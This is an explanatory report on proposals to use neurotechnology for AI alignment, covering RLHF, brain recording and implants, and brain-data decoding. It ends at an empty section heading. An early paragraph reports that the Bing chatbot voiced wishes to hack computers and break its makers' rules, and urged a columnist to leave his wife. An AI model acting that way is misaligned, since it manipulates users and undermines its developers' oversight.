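# Neurotechnology routes to AI alignment: brain data, reward signals, human enhancement, value formation, cyborgism and brain emulation

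## What are the six routes, and where does the classification come from?

Neurotechnology consists of tools that measure, model or change the activity of a nervous system, such as scalp electrodes, brain scanners, implanted chips and computer models of neural circuits. Most of it serves medicine and basic research. A few researchers think it might also help with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values and intentions. Some of their proposals would train AI models on recordings of people's brains, some would use implants to make alignment researchers cleverer, and the most ambitious would run a copy of a human brain on a computer. In January 2023, participants in a short workshop sorted the proposals into six kinds, which are the six routes this report examines.

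Alignment failures can occur in everyday software. In February 2023 the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose tested a chatbot attached to the Bing search engine. It produced messages about wanting to hack computers and break its makers' rules, then declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a neuroscientist's essay in The Transmitter, contrasts that chatbot with newer AI agents. The chatbot could affect the world only by talking to somebody, whereas agents operate computers themselves, so the same sort of misbehaviour could now do direct damage.

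### How a model learns what people want

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, mostly things that people wrote, over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but is good only at continuing text.

That is less useful than it sounds. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output began with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The output of a model of the same size with further training gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

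Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's explicit judgements of its outputs. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train the base model on many examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. Next they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the main model writes answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

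The usual mathematics of the middle step, the Bradley–Terry model, is simple. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The only human input is which answer the person chose. Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it does not record the person's reasons, doubts or discomfort.

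This later training now includes more than RLHF. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly reward a model when a computer can verify that its answer is right. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists, as is the case for most questions of value.

### Why anyone would look to the brain

The case for neurotechnology starts from the complaint that text and ratings record only a small part of what people think and value. There is decent evidence that alignment researchers have been casual about this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The exact figures call for some caution, because the annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only about 75% of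 the time. The sample also came from papers citing four early works, at least three of which are about learning from human feedback or preferences, so preferences were bound to feature heavily. Still, the overall finding would hold even if the figures were off by a good deal.

Brain scans would not necessarily reveal the missing part. Smart and colleagues point towards anthropology and social philosophy, because they think values belong to communities and to a way of life. If they are right, better recordings of individuals would miss much the same thing that ratings miss.

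*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the argument for brain data in particular. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, and A(t) is what the person observably does, such as typing a sentence or picking the better of two answers. All voluntary actions originate in brain activity, so A is a kind of projection of B that loses most of the detail. AI models learn about people almost entirely from A. B*(t) is whatever a scanner or an implant records of B. It is a crude approximation, but it may contain things that never show up in A, and a model trained on B* as well as text could learn them.

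The whole argument depends on that claim, which Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, presents as a hypothesis. The extra information in a recording also has to bear on what the person values, not just on functions such as breathing and balance, and somebody has to be able to decode it.

Researchers could also simply ask people more questions. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue that brain data would be worth collecting over behavioural data in two situations: when behaviour cannot reveal the information at all, or when brain recording yields more bits per dollar. They consider the second condition hard to meet. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, one estimate puts a wide range of other overt behaviour at no more than 10, and crowdsourcing makes behavioural data very cheap to collect.

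Another reason for interest in the brain is that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they often cooperate, read each other's intentions and cope with unfamiliar situations. Mineault and colleagues hope to find out how brains produce these traits and build the mechanisms into machines. They add that humans also wage war and favour their own kind, so they recommend copying only selected properties.

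### The workshop and its six routes

The six-way classification comes from a two-hour workshop of sixteen technical researchers and specialists in January 2023. The idea for the workshop arose in November 2022 at a weekend gathering in Paris of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, where some of those interested in the subject decided it deserved its own session. The workshop aimed to collect a wide range of ideas, with a preference for those that might produce results soon. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, set the working definitions in an opening keynote. The participants then brainstormed, grouped their ideas into clusters, and ranked the clusters by timeline, feasibility and impact. Nobody chose to join the group on cost, so the organisers quickly did that ranking themselves. In May 2023, Lisa Thiergart and Sumner Norman wrote up the results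 in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. They describe their account as preliminary and warn that two hours probably did not produce an exhaustive list.

The first cluster was using brain-computer interfaces to extract human knowledge, or brain data for short. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer to use, and some BCIs also stimulate the brain. Developers already train models to imitate human text and images, and this route would add the brain activity behind them. In one of the workshop's examples, researchers gather an enormous set of brain recordings, let a learning algorithm find "value spaces" in them without labels, and use those spaces to steer a model by directly altering its internal activity.

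Enhancement means using neurotechnology to make people more capable, so they can keep up with AI or solve alignment sooner. The workshop's example was brain-to-brain communication, which would let AI researchers share a concept along with its context and meaning.

The third route, value formation, is the study of how humans come to have values, in order to train AI systems to form theirs in a similar way. As an example, the participants cited a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the brain contains innate structures that help moral reasoning develop. If researchers found such a structure, developers could build it into an AI and then train the AI much as a child learns. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has a more specific candidate. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes it, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly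 hardwired part that sets the goals and rewards for that learning.

Cyborgism is the interleaving of human and AI thinking. Some people use the word only for soft cyborgism, which means working closely with language models through ordinary software. The workshop also included hard cyborgism, which uses immersive or implanted devices. The workshop's example was a model that takes brain activity as input instead of text. People would think about good things, and recordings of their brain activity would condition the model's behavior.

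Whole brain emulation would reproduce a brain's function in a computer model built from measurements of the brain's structure and activity. An emulation of a particular person should have that person's values along with the rest of their cognition. One workshop example was a team of uploaded humans working on the alignment problem.

The last route is brain reward, in which a BCI supplies the reward signal for a reinforcement learning system. In the workshop's most ambitious version, large numbers of people wear such devices while an AI presents them with hypothetical actions and uses their neural responses to determine which actions to prefer.

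### Two other ways of dividing the field

In 2021, before the workshop, the philosopher Robert Long divided the uses of BCIs into enhancement, merge and alignment aid, crediting an unpublished draft by Borg and Anders Sandberg. Enhancement is the same idea as the workshop's. Merge means humans and AI systems joining into something like a single agent, a prospect that Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both promoted. Alignment aid means using brain recordings to give existing alignment methods more or better data, for instance by replacing a person's yes-or-no approval with a more detailed measurement of their reaction. Long focused on alignment aid and left open whether it would work better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10.

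Merge is the weakest of the three. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav could not find a public explanation of what merging would involve and how it would make AI safer. Most versions amounted to faster interaction between a person and a computer.

The later roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, which runs to well over a hundred pages, instead sorts its eight proposals by what neuroscience would contribute: a model of the senses, a detailed simulation, a training signal or a set of analytical methods. It also gives the safety property at stake in each proposal. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, such as a photograph of a chihuahua with imperceptible noise that makes an image classifier label it a microwave. Specification means getting a system to do what its makers meant, and assurance means being able to check that it does. A few proposals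 aim instead to simulate brains, along with every safety-relevant property that a human mind has.

The three schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Workshop route (2023) | Long's division (2021) | Nearest proposals in the NeuroAI roadmap (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain data | Alignment aid | Fine-tune AI on brain data |
| Brain reward | Alignment aid | Fine-tune AI on brain data, in part |
| Value formation | No equivalent | Infer the brain's loss functions; evolutionary curriculum |
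| Enhancement | Enhancement | None |
| Cyborgism | Merge, with some enhancement | None |
| Whole brain emulation | No equivalent | Biophysically detailed models; embodied digital twins |
| No equivalent | No equivalent | Interpretability; sensory systems; cognitive architectures |

Long was writing about interfaces and so left out emulation and the study of moral development. The roadmap covers the properties of AI systems, so it leaves out ways to make researchers smarter or better equipped.

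The bottom row matters more because it shows what the workshop left out. One omission is the interpretability proposal. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to work out what networks of neurons are doing, and their methods carry over to artificial networks. The proposal needs no implants or human recordings. In their closing discussion, Thiergart and Norman mention a "neuro & interpretability" cluster that is affordable and might yield crucial insights, but it is not one of their six. It may have been lost when the participants merged their ideas. The workshop also left out robust artificial senses and cognitive architectures, which are programs modelled on how people reason.

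Later groups have used other classifications. In May 2024, the Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley for a two-day workshop on emulation, chaired by Allison Duettmann and Sandberg. Its report has four pathways: high-fidelity emulation, low-fidelity emulation, BCI-based approaches and "prosocial" approaches, which would build an understanding of empathy and human relationships into AI. Two of the four are forms of emulation, the workshop's subject. All of these lists reflect the distinctions that particular groups found useful, not a discovered structure of the problem. The six routes are useful mainly because they cover more than the other lists do.

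### Overlaps, and a simpler grouping

The six routes also overlap. The workshop's example of cyborgism, a model conditioned on recordings of people thinking about good things, is really a case of brain data, because nobody's thinking is interleaved with anything once the recordings exist. Brain reward overlaps with brain data too. In one of the workshop's reward examples, BCIs measure well-being across humanity and developers use the results in AI training later, which makes the stored recordings a dataset.

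By Thiergart and Norman's count, every route except value formation includes approaches that require recordings from living, behaving people. Better recording technology could therefore advance five routes at once, as well as ordinary AI research. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026), the announcement of a session at an Australian AI safety forum, describes a chain in which neurotechnology yields more brain data, the data yield better models of the brain, and AI researchers build on those models.

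A deeper problem with the list is that the routes address different questions. Brain data is a proposal about what an AI should learn from, while enhancement is a proposal about who should do the research. Testing them therefore requires different evidence. Researchers can test brain data by training one model with brain recordings and one without, then comparing how they behave. This comparison can't test enhancement, which leaves the AI unchanged and relies on the hope that more capable people will solve alignment.

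The routes are easier to sort by what they change. Brain data, brain reward and value formation change what an AI learns from, or how it learns. Enhancement and cyborgism strengthen the people who do alignment research. Whole brain emulation copies a person. The copy could serve as the advanced AI itself, in the hope that it would keep human values, or it could work alongside alignment researchers. A partial brain emulation, which captures some of what makes a brain intelligent without reproducing a particular person, would not provide such a colleague and might not have human values.

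## How much of a living human brain can be read or stimulated?

Most of the six routes need recordings from living people, so their prospects depend partly on what instruments can detect. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, which signal by firing voltage pulses called spikes that each last about a millisecond. A perfect recording would capture every spike from every neuron. No method available for people comes close, and each requires giving up detail, speed, coverage or an intact skull.

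*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes two approaches. Bottom-up researchers start with single cells and synapses and try to scale up to a whole brain. Top-down researchers measure a whole living brain at lower resolution. Thiergart and Norman think the top-down approach is more promising for alignment, partly because it produces useful results throughout its development.

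### Recording through the skull

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp. A single neuron's contribution is far too weak to detect there, so the signal reflects huge numbers of neurons active in synchrony. The skull also spreads the signal across the scalp, so EEG can time an event to within milliseconds but locate it only to within centimetres. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields of the same currents. Bone hardly distorts these fields, which makes their source easier to locate, but they are so faint that the equipment normally needs a shielded room.

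Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measure changes in blood oxygen instead. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood over several seconds. fMRI covers the whole brain, including the deep structures that EEG mostly misses. Its resolution is about a millimetre, but a cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains tens of thousands of neurons. fNIRS shines light through the skull from a wearable cap and measures what returns, but the light reaches only the outer cortex.

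| Method | What it measures | Finest detail | Timing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Mostly outer cortex |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds | Mostly outer cortex |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | About 1 mm | About 1 second | Whole brain |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen | Centimetres | Seconds | Outer cortex under the sensors |
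| Electrodes on the brain | Voltage at the brain's surface | Millimetres | Milliseconds | Area under the electrodes |
| Electrodes in the tissue | Spikes | Single neurons | Under a millisecond | Tissue around each tip |
| Optical microscopy (mainly animals) | Light from modified neurons | Single neurons | Fractions of a second | Shallow tissue |
| Ultrasound | Mostly blood flow | About 0.1 mm | Fractions of a second | Centimetres deep, usually through an opening in the skull |

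Coarse brain signals can still reveal a surprising amount when combined with a language model. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, cites an fMRI decoder that Tang and colleagues built in 2023. They scanned volunteers' brains during hours of listening to stories, then trained a model to predict each volunteer's brain response to any passage. To decode a new scan, a language model proposes wordings, the trained model predicts the brain response to each, and the software keeps the wordings whose predicted responses best match the scan. The results capture the gist better than the exact words. Decoders worked poorly on people they had not been trained on, and volunteers could defeat them by thinking about something else.

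A further problem with training AI on decoded thoughts is that some of the decoder's fluent output comes from the language model, so the output contains less information about the person than it appears to.

### Recording from inside the skull

Surgeons can avoid the blurring by laying electrodes directly on the brain, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). It resolves patches of tissue a few millimetres across, far too coarse to pick out single neurons. This resolution was enough for a 2023 system built by Metzger and colleagues to turn a paralysed patient's attempted speech into text, a synthetic voice like the patient's own, and the facial movements of an avatar.

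An electrode has to sit very close to individual neurons to pick them out, so it must be pushed into the tissue. The Utah array, a research standard for two decades, is a small grid of about a hundred stiff needles. Neuropixels probes, which researchers use mostly in animals, are much thinner and have many recording sites along each shank.

Optical methods can record neurons without pushing electrodes into the tissue. Researchers have genetically modified neurons in mice to glow when active and filmed about a million at once. But light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can image only shallow layers. Using this method in humans would probably require gene therapy and a window in the skull.

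Ultrasound penetrates soft tissue much better. *Distillation* puts its basic resolution at about 100 micrometres and notes that newer techniques improve on this. At today's resolution, ultrasound still averages over many cells. Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound devices, so the write-up's optimism about ultrasound deserves slightly less weight. Merge Labs, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, is also pursuing ultrasound, together with engineered molecules that would interact with neurons in place of electrodes. If either approach works, it could ease the trade-off between detail and damage.

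### Human implants in late 2026

Neuralink places a device in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts flexible threads with 1,024 electrodes into the brain. Software detects activity that accompanies intended movements and converts it into computer commands. The first user has used it to play video games, browse the internet and post on social media. Reuters reported that Neuralink had 12 users in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. By late November the company counted more than 30.

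On 25 November Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that supports an application to sell a device. The company calls it the first such trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has given permission only to run a study, and the implant remains experimental. People with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. The announcement did not give the trial's size or length.

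The Texas company Paradromics completed its first long-term human implantation in June 2026, at the University of Michigan. The device reads speech-related activity across hundreds of channels. The participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, can still speak a little, but few people other than her husband understand her. In September Paradromics reported that she had held a phone call with her grandchildren through the implant. When the researchers first let her choose her own words, she said "Okay, I have a lot to say", and the system decoded the sentence without error. The study has three sites, and in October the FDA dropped a rule that participants must live within four hours' drive of a site.

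Paradromics' product page, *Platform*, advertises a data rate above 200 bits per second, twenty times that of any other BCI. Engineers measured this rate in sheep by playing them sequences of tones and decoding from the auditory cortex which tones they had heard. The test shows how much the hardware can pick up about a known sound, not how quickly a person can express a thought, so it doesn't show that the implant could outpace speech, which conveys about 39 bits per second.

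Synchron avoids opening the skull. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube that carries 16 electrodes in the first version. It is inserted through the jugular vein and stays in a blood vessel beside the brain. In June 2026 the company was preparing its own pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). That November it paused enrollment in a trial of the second version because of a problem with the lead connecting the electrodes to the implanted electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese report on the pause, says that the company had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not asked it to pause.

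Ten people received the first version, and one has used it for more than five years. The signals it recorded stayed stable over twelve months. But Huxiu points out that better AI can't fully compensate for the limits of electrodes that record through a blood vessel wall and can only be placed where there are vessels.

Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that rests on the brain's surface. The FDA cleared it in April 2025 for up to 30 days of use, so Precision can sell it for temporary use in hospitals but not as a permanent interface. The Biotech Times' *Precision Neuroscience appoints Nevro founder Alataris as president* (2026) reports that the company has since raised $250 million and hired two executives to lead its commercial work.

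These companies attract most of the attention, but university teams have implanted Utah arrays in people since 2004. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (June 2025) described Neuralink as far behind earlier entrants despite its lead in funding and publicity. One of the best-known participants in university research is Casey Harrell, who has severe paralysis. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes how an experimental implant with 256 electrodes lets him talk again.

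Such small numbers of electrodes can restore speech, which is encouraging for patients but less so for anyone who wants to learn about human values. Most of these implants sit in or near the areas that control movement, because their users have lost movement or speech. The decoders mostly extract what the person was about to do or say. In Donoso's terms, the recording B* adds little to the observable behaviour A, at least for someone who can talk normally.

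Inner speech is a partial exception. Paradromics found distinct patterns of activity when its participant attempted speech and when she only imagined it. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* also cites a 2025 study in which Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech from implanted electrodes with reasonable accuracy. Their system starts only when the user silently thinks the passphrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which prevents it from decoding private thoughts by accident. So implants can detect some words that a person never says aloud, but much of what an alignment researcher might want, such as disgust or unease, probably involves structures deeper in the brain.

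### The damage that electrodes do

Neuroscientist Markus Meister proposed measuring the harm an electrode does by its "butcher number", the number of neurons it destroys for each one it records. In a comment on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, Norman puts this number at about 200 for a Utah array and 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe.

If a device has butcher number b, then recording n neurons destroys b × n others. The two groups together cannot exceed the whole brain, so the largest fraction anyone could record is

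1 / (1 + b).

Utah arrays could record about 0.5% of the brain's neurons by the time they had killed the rest. Neuropixels could record about 29%, killing the other 71%. Norman concludes that whole-brain recording would need a butcher number (neurons killed per neuron recorded) of zero, which electrodes that record single neurons probably can't reach.

By the same arithmetic, smaller projects would do much less damage. An implant that recorded a million neurons at the Neuropixels ratio would destroy 2.5 million, or one in 40,000 of the brain's neurons. All the damage would fall in the region of interest, so it might matter more than it would if spread across the brain, but it doesn't rule out implants far larger than today's. The practical obstacles to those are wiring, heat, surgery and durability.

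There is little evidence on how long implants keep working. In the weeks after the first Neuralink operation, some of the electrode threads pulled out of the brain, and the company had to adjust its software to recover the lost performance. In October 2026, Paradromics reported more than four years of stable recording in two sheep, with no movement of the electrodes, but results from two healthy sheep can't establish how often an implant will fail in people.

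Tu (2026) reviewed the human evidence in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* and found that studies had few patients, sometimes included the same patients as other studies, and had incomplete long-term follow-up. Complications include wound problems, neurological harm from surgery, and the loss of an ability that the participant has come to depend on. Tu declines to call any implant design generally safe. Severely paralysed patients may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy alignment researcher has much less to gain from an implant and more to lose.

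### Why writing lags behind reading

Engineers can read from a brain without understanding it very well, because a decoder needs only a reliable statistical link between the recorded activity and what the person intended. A user who sees a mistake can also correct it. To write something into a brain, engineers would have to know which pattern of activity has the desired effect and then produce it in the right cells. An electrode can't be that selective, because its current excites whatever cells and passing fibres lie nearby.

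Stimulation works best where the anatomy makes it simple. A cochlear implant can restore useful hearing with about two dozen electrodes because the inner ear arranges its nerve fibres by pitch. In Parkinson's disease, doctors use electrodes deep in the brain to disrupt an abnormal rhythm. The newer, adaptive form of this treatment measures that rhythm and adjusts the stimulation to match, so one device both reads and stimulates the brain.

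Other devices are also starting to combine reading and stimulation. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander) reports on a stroke patient with a CorTec implant that stimulates the brain to help restore movement. The patient has also used the implant to control a computer. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first time one implant has done both.

Transmitting a concept from one researcher to another, as in the workshop's example of enhancement, would be unlike any of this. Software would have to find the pattern for the concept in the first brain, translate it into the corresponding pattern in the second, and reproduce that pattern across what may be a very large number of neurons. The fMRI decoders that failed to transfer between people suggest that the translation would be hard even if the hardware existed.

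Methods that work from outside the skull, such as magnetic pulses and focused ultrasound, affect too many neurons at once to target them individually. In mice, researchers can use light to activate individually chosen neurons, but only after modifying them genetically. One commenter on the workshop write-up thought that the most promising enhancements would require both reading and stimulating neurons at massive scale, and asked whether any method could plausibly stimulate more than hundreds of thousands of them. Today's human implants stimulate far fewer than that.

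### How long until every neuron?

Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at the same time doubled roughly every 7.4 years over about sixty years. In the same comment, Norman used this trend to estimate when electrodes might record a whole brain. Norman assumed a starting point of 10,000 neurons in 2023, calling it optimistic, and arrived at 2030 for a mouse brain of 10^8 neurons and 2104 for a human brain of 10^11.

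Those dates do not follow from the assumptions. The number of doublings required is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting number:

- Mouse: log₂(10^8 / 10^4) ≈ 13.3 doublings, or about 98 years, which gives roughly 2121.
- Human: log₂(10^11 / 10^4) ≈ 23.3 doublings, or about 172 years, which gives roughly 2195.

Norman's two dates are correctly 74 years apart, because a human brain has a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain and a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. But the first date, 2030, is wrong. It allows only about one doubling after 2023, so the starting point would have had to be around 50 million neurons.

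The corrected dates are not good forecasts either, because researchers set records in animals and human implants lag behind. Norman suggests assuming about one neuron per electrode, so a device with 1,024 electrodes samples about one neuron in every hundred million. Starting from 1,000 neurons instead of 10,000 adds another 25 years.

On the other hand, microscopes can already film a million mouse neurons, far more than Norman's starting point, and a new technique could break the trend again. But even if the doubling time halved from now on, recording every human neuron would still take until about 2109. To record them all by 2040, starting from 10,000 in 2023, researchers would have had to double the number about every nine months.

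### Which routes need single neurons?

Of these routes, using brain data as a reward signal requires the least detailed recordings. A signal might be useful even if it shows only that a person noticed an error or disliked something, and EEG can detect some such reactions.

Researchers can also start with coarse brain recordings. fMRI reaches the deep structures involved in emotion, although each volunteer has to lie in a scanner. Nobody knows how much more useful finer resolution would make the data. An implant that records a thousand motor neurons precisely could easily reveal less about a person's values than a blurred picture of the whole brain.

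Soft cyborgism needs no access to neurons, and how much hard cyborgism needs depends on the device. Enhancement's requirements also vary widely. Someone could try to improve attention with crude stimulation from outside the skull, but communicating concepts from brain to brain would probably require both reading and stimulating very large numbers of neurons precisely. Another commenter on the workshop write-up guessed that most of the interesting possibilities require more than a million precise connections, and Norman agreed that bandwidth was the bottleneck.

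The value formation route can make some progress with brain scans and studies of behaviour, but testing Byrnes's theory about the hardwired part of the brain will require much finer detail. The hypothalamus, one of the structures in that part, contains many small groups of cells with different functions, and fMRI blurs them together. Researchers will have to do most of this testing in animals.

Whole brain emulation is the most demanding route. Its proponents can get the wiring by slicing and scanning preserved brains, but they also need recordings of living neurons to work out how the cells behave. They could measure many smaller samples, largely in animals, rather than every neuron in a living person, and hope that the rules they learn apply to the rest of the brain.

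## Does training an AI on human brain data give it more human values?

Nobody has shown that it does. Training AI models on brain recordings has made their internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans, and has sometimes improved how the models handle language. The one direct attempt with moral judgements, in 2024, failed, but it was too small to be much evidence against the idea.

### What a recording could add

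Donoso argues that observable behaviour A is a projection of brain activity B, so a recording B* may hold information that never reaches A. Donoso calls this the generative brain principle and considers an extreme case. Decoders can already turn some brain activity into text. With unlimited recordings of good enough quality, researchers could in principle reconstruct every piece of human writing in a model's training data. The text already exists and costs far less, so the recordings would be useful for the other information they contain, which might show how the person came to write those words.

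When someone chooses between two words, the finished text contains only the chosen one. Donoso suggests that a brain scan might also show how rewarding a candidate word seemed (in the ventral striatum), how confident the person felt about the sentence so far (in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex), and whether they were inclined to abandon that line of thought (in the anterior cingulate cortex). Robert Long makes a similar case in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* and credits most of it to conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

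The word-by-word version isn't possible with today's instruments. fMRI can measure activity in the ventral striatum, but a speaker says several words in the second or two between images. Each of these regions also takes part in many processes, so activity there doesn't prove that a particular one occurred. Donoso acknowledges this last problem and thinks better methods can reduce it.

Information theory gives a more exact version of the hypothesis. If V is what a person values, brain data helps only if

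I(V; B* | A) > 0,

where the left side is the information that a recording gives about V to someone who already has A. It can never exceed the uncertainty about V that remains once A is known. The case for brain data is therefore strongest when A is a single click on the better of two answers. It weakens as A grows to include interviews, explanations and choices with real stakes.

Donoso also proposes a method for reasoning, "chain of thought from human brain". Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. Donoso would record people's brain activity as they solve problems and extract signals such as how reliable their current approach seems to them. A model would learn to continue a line of reasoning when that signal is high, break the step into smaller ones when it is intermediate, and try another line when it is low.

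This proposal includes no experiment. Hard problems take people hours or days, but scanning sessions are short, so Donoso suggests recording short tasks and letting the model combine what it learns from them. Even if that worked, the AI would reason more like a person but would not necessarily care about what people care about. Developers can also train models to reason without a scanner, by rewarding answers that a computer can check.

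### What decoders recover now

Decoders are the best evidence that brain recordings contain usable detail. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) shows how quickly they have improved for paralysed people who attempt to speak. In 2021 Moses and colleagues' system had a 50-word vocabulary and got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues reached 97.5% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. By 2026 they had reported that one participant produced 1.96 million words over more than 3,800 hours of home use, including idle time. The system ran at 56 words a minute and got 99.2% of words right when the participant copied set sentences.

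Results vary widely between patients. Jude and colleagues worked with a locked-in person on a ventilator who had long been unable to speak. Their decoder got 22% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 48% wrong in its best session with an unrestricted vocabulary.

Much of the accuracy comes from a language model that turns uncertain sounds into plausible sentences. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that, before the language model was applied, a decoder built by Willett and colleagues in 2023 got about 20% of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, wrong. It did almost as well when the participant mouthed the words silently. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, left out the external language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. Many of these errors were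 misplaced word boundaries, so the output is more readable than it would be if the errors fell at random, when only about a quarter of five-letter words would come out intact (0.762^5 ≈ 0.26).

Inner speech is harder to decode. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes an experiment that used implanted electrodes to identify silently spoken words with up to 91% accuracy, but the participants had only eight words to choose from.

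Decoders that record from outside the skull can recover at best a rough gist of free inner speech. In *MindAlign*, Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) asked five people to look at photographs in an fMRI scanner and silently describe them in Japanese. Their software converts each scan into eight vectors and places these at the start of a language model's input, where a written prompt would normally go. The model then writes a description. The researchers scored each description from 0 to 1 by how much wording it shared, in the same order, with one that the participant wrote afterwards. Each participant's average score was between 0.25 and 0.39 from the scan alone, and between 0.30 and 0.42 with the photograph as well.

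Some of the score comes from the photograph. When Liu and colleagues replaced the scan with random noise and kept the photograph, scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.34. This drop may exaggerate the scan's contribution, because noise could confuse a model that had learned to expect real scans. The target was also imprecise. Participants described the whole picture once and then individual objects in it, but the researchers compared all four attempts with the same written description.

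This falls far short of reading values. Most decoders recover things that a healthy person could say aloud. Mineault and colleagues compared published decoding rates and found about 13 bits per second for speech decoded from implants and 7 for text decoded from fMRI. These rates measure how quickly a decoder recovers a word or choice that the experimenter already knows, not how much a recording contains about motives that the person never expressed.

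### Looking for values in the recordings

The workshop wanted values rather than words, and its participants suggested several ways to get them.

One was the search for "value spaces" without labels. An algorithm would find a small number of dimensions along which the recordings vary, some of which might correspond to values. Researchers would then use activation steering, which pushes a language model's internal activity in the matching direction as it writes. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a method without labels may be less likely to fail when models or people's moral values change.

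Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, tried something close to this on a small scale, using MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 Chinese stories. Andric measured how closely the signals at different sensors rose and fell together, estimated the typical pattern for each word, and used an algorithm to reduce these patterns to 20 axes. Andric then linked the axes to the internal activity of small language models. Shifting a model's internal activity along some of the axes changed what it wrote.

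But the axes that worked best tracked how common a word is and whether it is a function word like "the" or a content word like "table", rather than anything to do with values. The correlations with how pleasant or exciting a word is were only about 0.1. Andric's inputs also included word frequency, and the word-frequency axis depended heavily on them. When Andric rebuilt the axes without that input, the new version of this axis correlated at only 0.19 with the original. A steering direction that Andric computed from the language model alone also shifted word frequency further than the brain-derived one, though the brain-derived one made the text more fluent.

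Brains may still have value dimensions that this didn't reveal. People listening to stories spend much of their effort on processing words, so word patterns are likely to dominate the recordings. But a bigger dataset would have the same problem, because an algorithm that looks for regular patterns doesn't select for the morally important ones.

Researchers could solve that problem by labelling each stretch of recording with the trait or value that accompanied it, then training a model to recognise the labelled states and take them into account in its output. The obvious source of labels is the participants' own reports, but those reports are behaviour, which brain data is supposed to improve on. The model could still pick up finer gradations than the labels contain, but researchers would have trouble checking that these were gradations of the value and not of something that tends to accompany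 it, such as effort or arousal.

The remaining variant, which the workshop classed as cyborgism, would condition a model on recordings of people thinking about "positive stuff". Today's language models learn which text tends to follow which, so a prompt shapes what they produce. This model would instead learn which behaviour follows which brain state. The participants hoped brain activity would convey complex values more precisely than a written prompt.

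Liu and colleagues' software already uses brain activity in place of a prompt, so the basic connection works, but it conveys only the rough content of a picture. For values, researchers would need recordings of people in a wide range of situations, along with what those people did next. No such dataset is close to the size of the text that models learn from. Researchers would also have to decide whose good thoughts to use. People asked to think about something good may think of their children, a beach or revenge, and their recordings may have little in common beyond a pleasant mood.

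### Brain-tuning

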